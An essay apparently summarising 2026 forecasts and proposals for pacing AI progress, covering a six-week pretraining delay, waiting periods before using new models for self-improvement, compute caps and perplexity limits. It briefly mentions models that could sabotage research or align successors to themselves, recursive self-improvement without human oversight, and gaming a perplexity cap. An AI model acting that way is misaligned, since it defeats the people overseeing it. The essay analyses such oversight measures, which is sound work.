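More capable AI might take a long time to change the rest of society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where "normal" technologies include ones that transform society.

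One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up the discovery of drugs but clinical trials take years. Suppose a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test. If discovery becomes ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 8.2. If discovery becomes infinitely fast, the total falls to 8 years, which is about ten weeks less.

Kapoor and colleagues treat such delays as changeable. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and how regulators should change. They also want society to become more resilient to AI's harms, and consider this resilience the most neglected defence.

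The usual reply is that machines will do the organising too. The AI Futures Project forecasts a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work. That would include much of the planning and administration that slows organisations down. In 1985, Solomonoff expected machines to run very large projects, such as space programmes, and to predict the results of social action. He noted that publishing such a prediction can change what people do, so in some cases no public prediction would be correct.

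The reply is convincing where delays come from a shortage of skilled labour. Machines could plan a clinical trial and write the report in days, but they would still have to wait five years to learn whether patients survive that long, and they would still need people's permission to change the rules. However, slow organisations delay benefits more reliably than harms, because patients gain nothing from a medical AI until a hospital adopts it, while a system that breaks into computers can do harm without anyone adopting it.

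Slow steps could also hold back AI research itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapts the AI Futures Project's model to include this difference. The adapted model separates judging whether a small experiment will also work at large scale, which researchers can check, from judging whether better test scores reflect anything of real value. TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if machines improve equally fast at both, and in February 2029 if they improve only one sixth as fast at the second. The one-sixth figure is an assumption, but it delays TED-AI by 20 months, while the AI Futures Project expects even a strict cap on research compute to cause a delay of only about a year.

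### What a six-week delay gains

Companies have begun to test whether they can slow down on purpose. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and adding that no safety incident prompted it. A commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway.

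Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the project thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The effect is so small because only the training run is delayed. Researchers continue their experiments with help from existing AI systems, and the run can use whatever they have learned by the time it starts in January. They lose only the extra help the new model would have given them if it had arrived six weeks earlier.

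A rough calculation, much simpler than the project's model, shows how little that can be. Suppose that the new model would raise the pace of research by a fraction x. Doing without it for 42 days costs 42x days of work at the old pace. At the new pace, that work takes

42x/(1 + x) days.

A delay of 2 to 3 days corresponds to an x of 5 to 8%. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb for combining labour and compute, the new model would speed up research by that much if it made researchers 9 to 14% more productive. Even a model that made research 50% faster would have been worth only 14 days. Anthropic could also use the idle chips for other experiments. With 10% more compute for experiments, research would go about 4% faster, which would recover nearly two of the lost days.

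### Limits on the pace

Amodei also proposes limiting the feedback loop itself by law. For 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. This is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

If every round of improvement had to include such a wait, Ord's theorem would rule out infinite change in finite time. The finite acceleration would hardly change, because research would continue during the wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

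A cap on compute would slow research more directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research on capabilities. They would cap this share at 15% and move the excess to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. By Greenblatt's rule, the loss of compute alone would cut the pace of research roughly in half. The effect could be larger, because AI systems doing the research would have to run on the same 15%.

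| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until TED-AI | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, 3.5 to 5 months until TED-AI | Lifland |
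| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute from January 2027 | about a year until an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they do not independently confirm one another. In the figures for the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that companies apply it to every small improvement, which Amodei's proposal does not require.

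According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Only the compute cap comes close to providing that much time. The AI Futures Project wants many years and would pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

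METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half after allowing for growth in research compute. If that is right, restricting compute would work better than METR's figure suggests. A cap would also take effect immediately, whereas the benefits of a waiting period build up over time. For that reason, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine the two.

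Other proposals limit the models instead of the chips. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest allowing companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would also delay when a model could sabotage research and align its successor to itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models below some perplexity until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

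Companies could game a limit on pre-training perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that an extremely capable model could avoid using the letter Z. If it gave Z a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter.

Ord's list of possible restrictions includes a limit on the monthly gain in capability. Such a limit would also need a measure that companies cannot easily game. Ord wants companies to report generation times, which may be easier to check. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that companies file a digital fingerprint of each version of a new model with an auditor. They could use that version only for safety testing for an initial 10 days, perhaps rising to 90. The filing dates would show the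 auditor how quickly one model follows another, but not how much better each one is.
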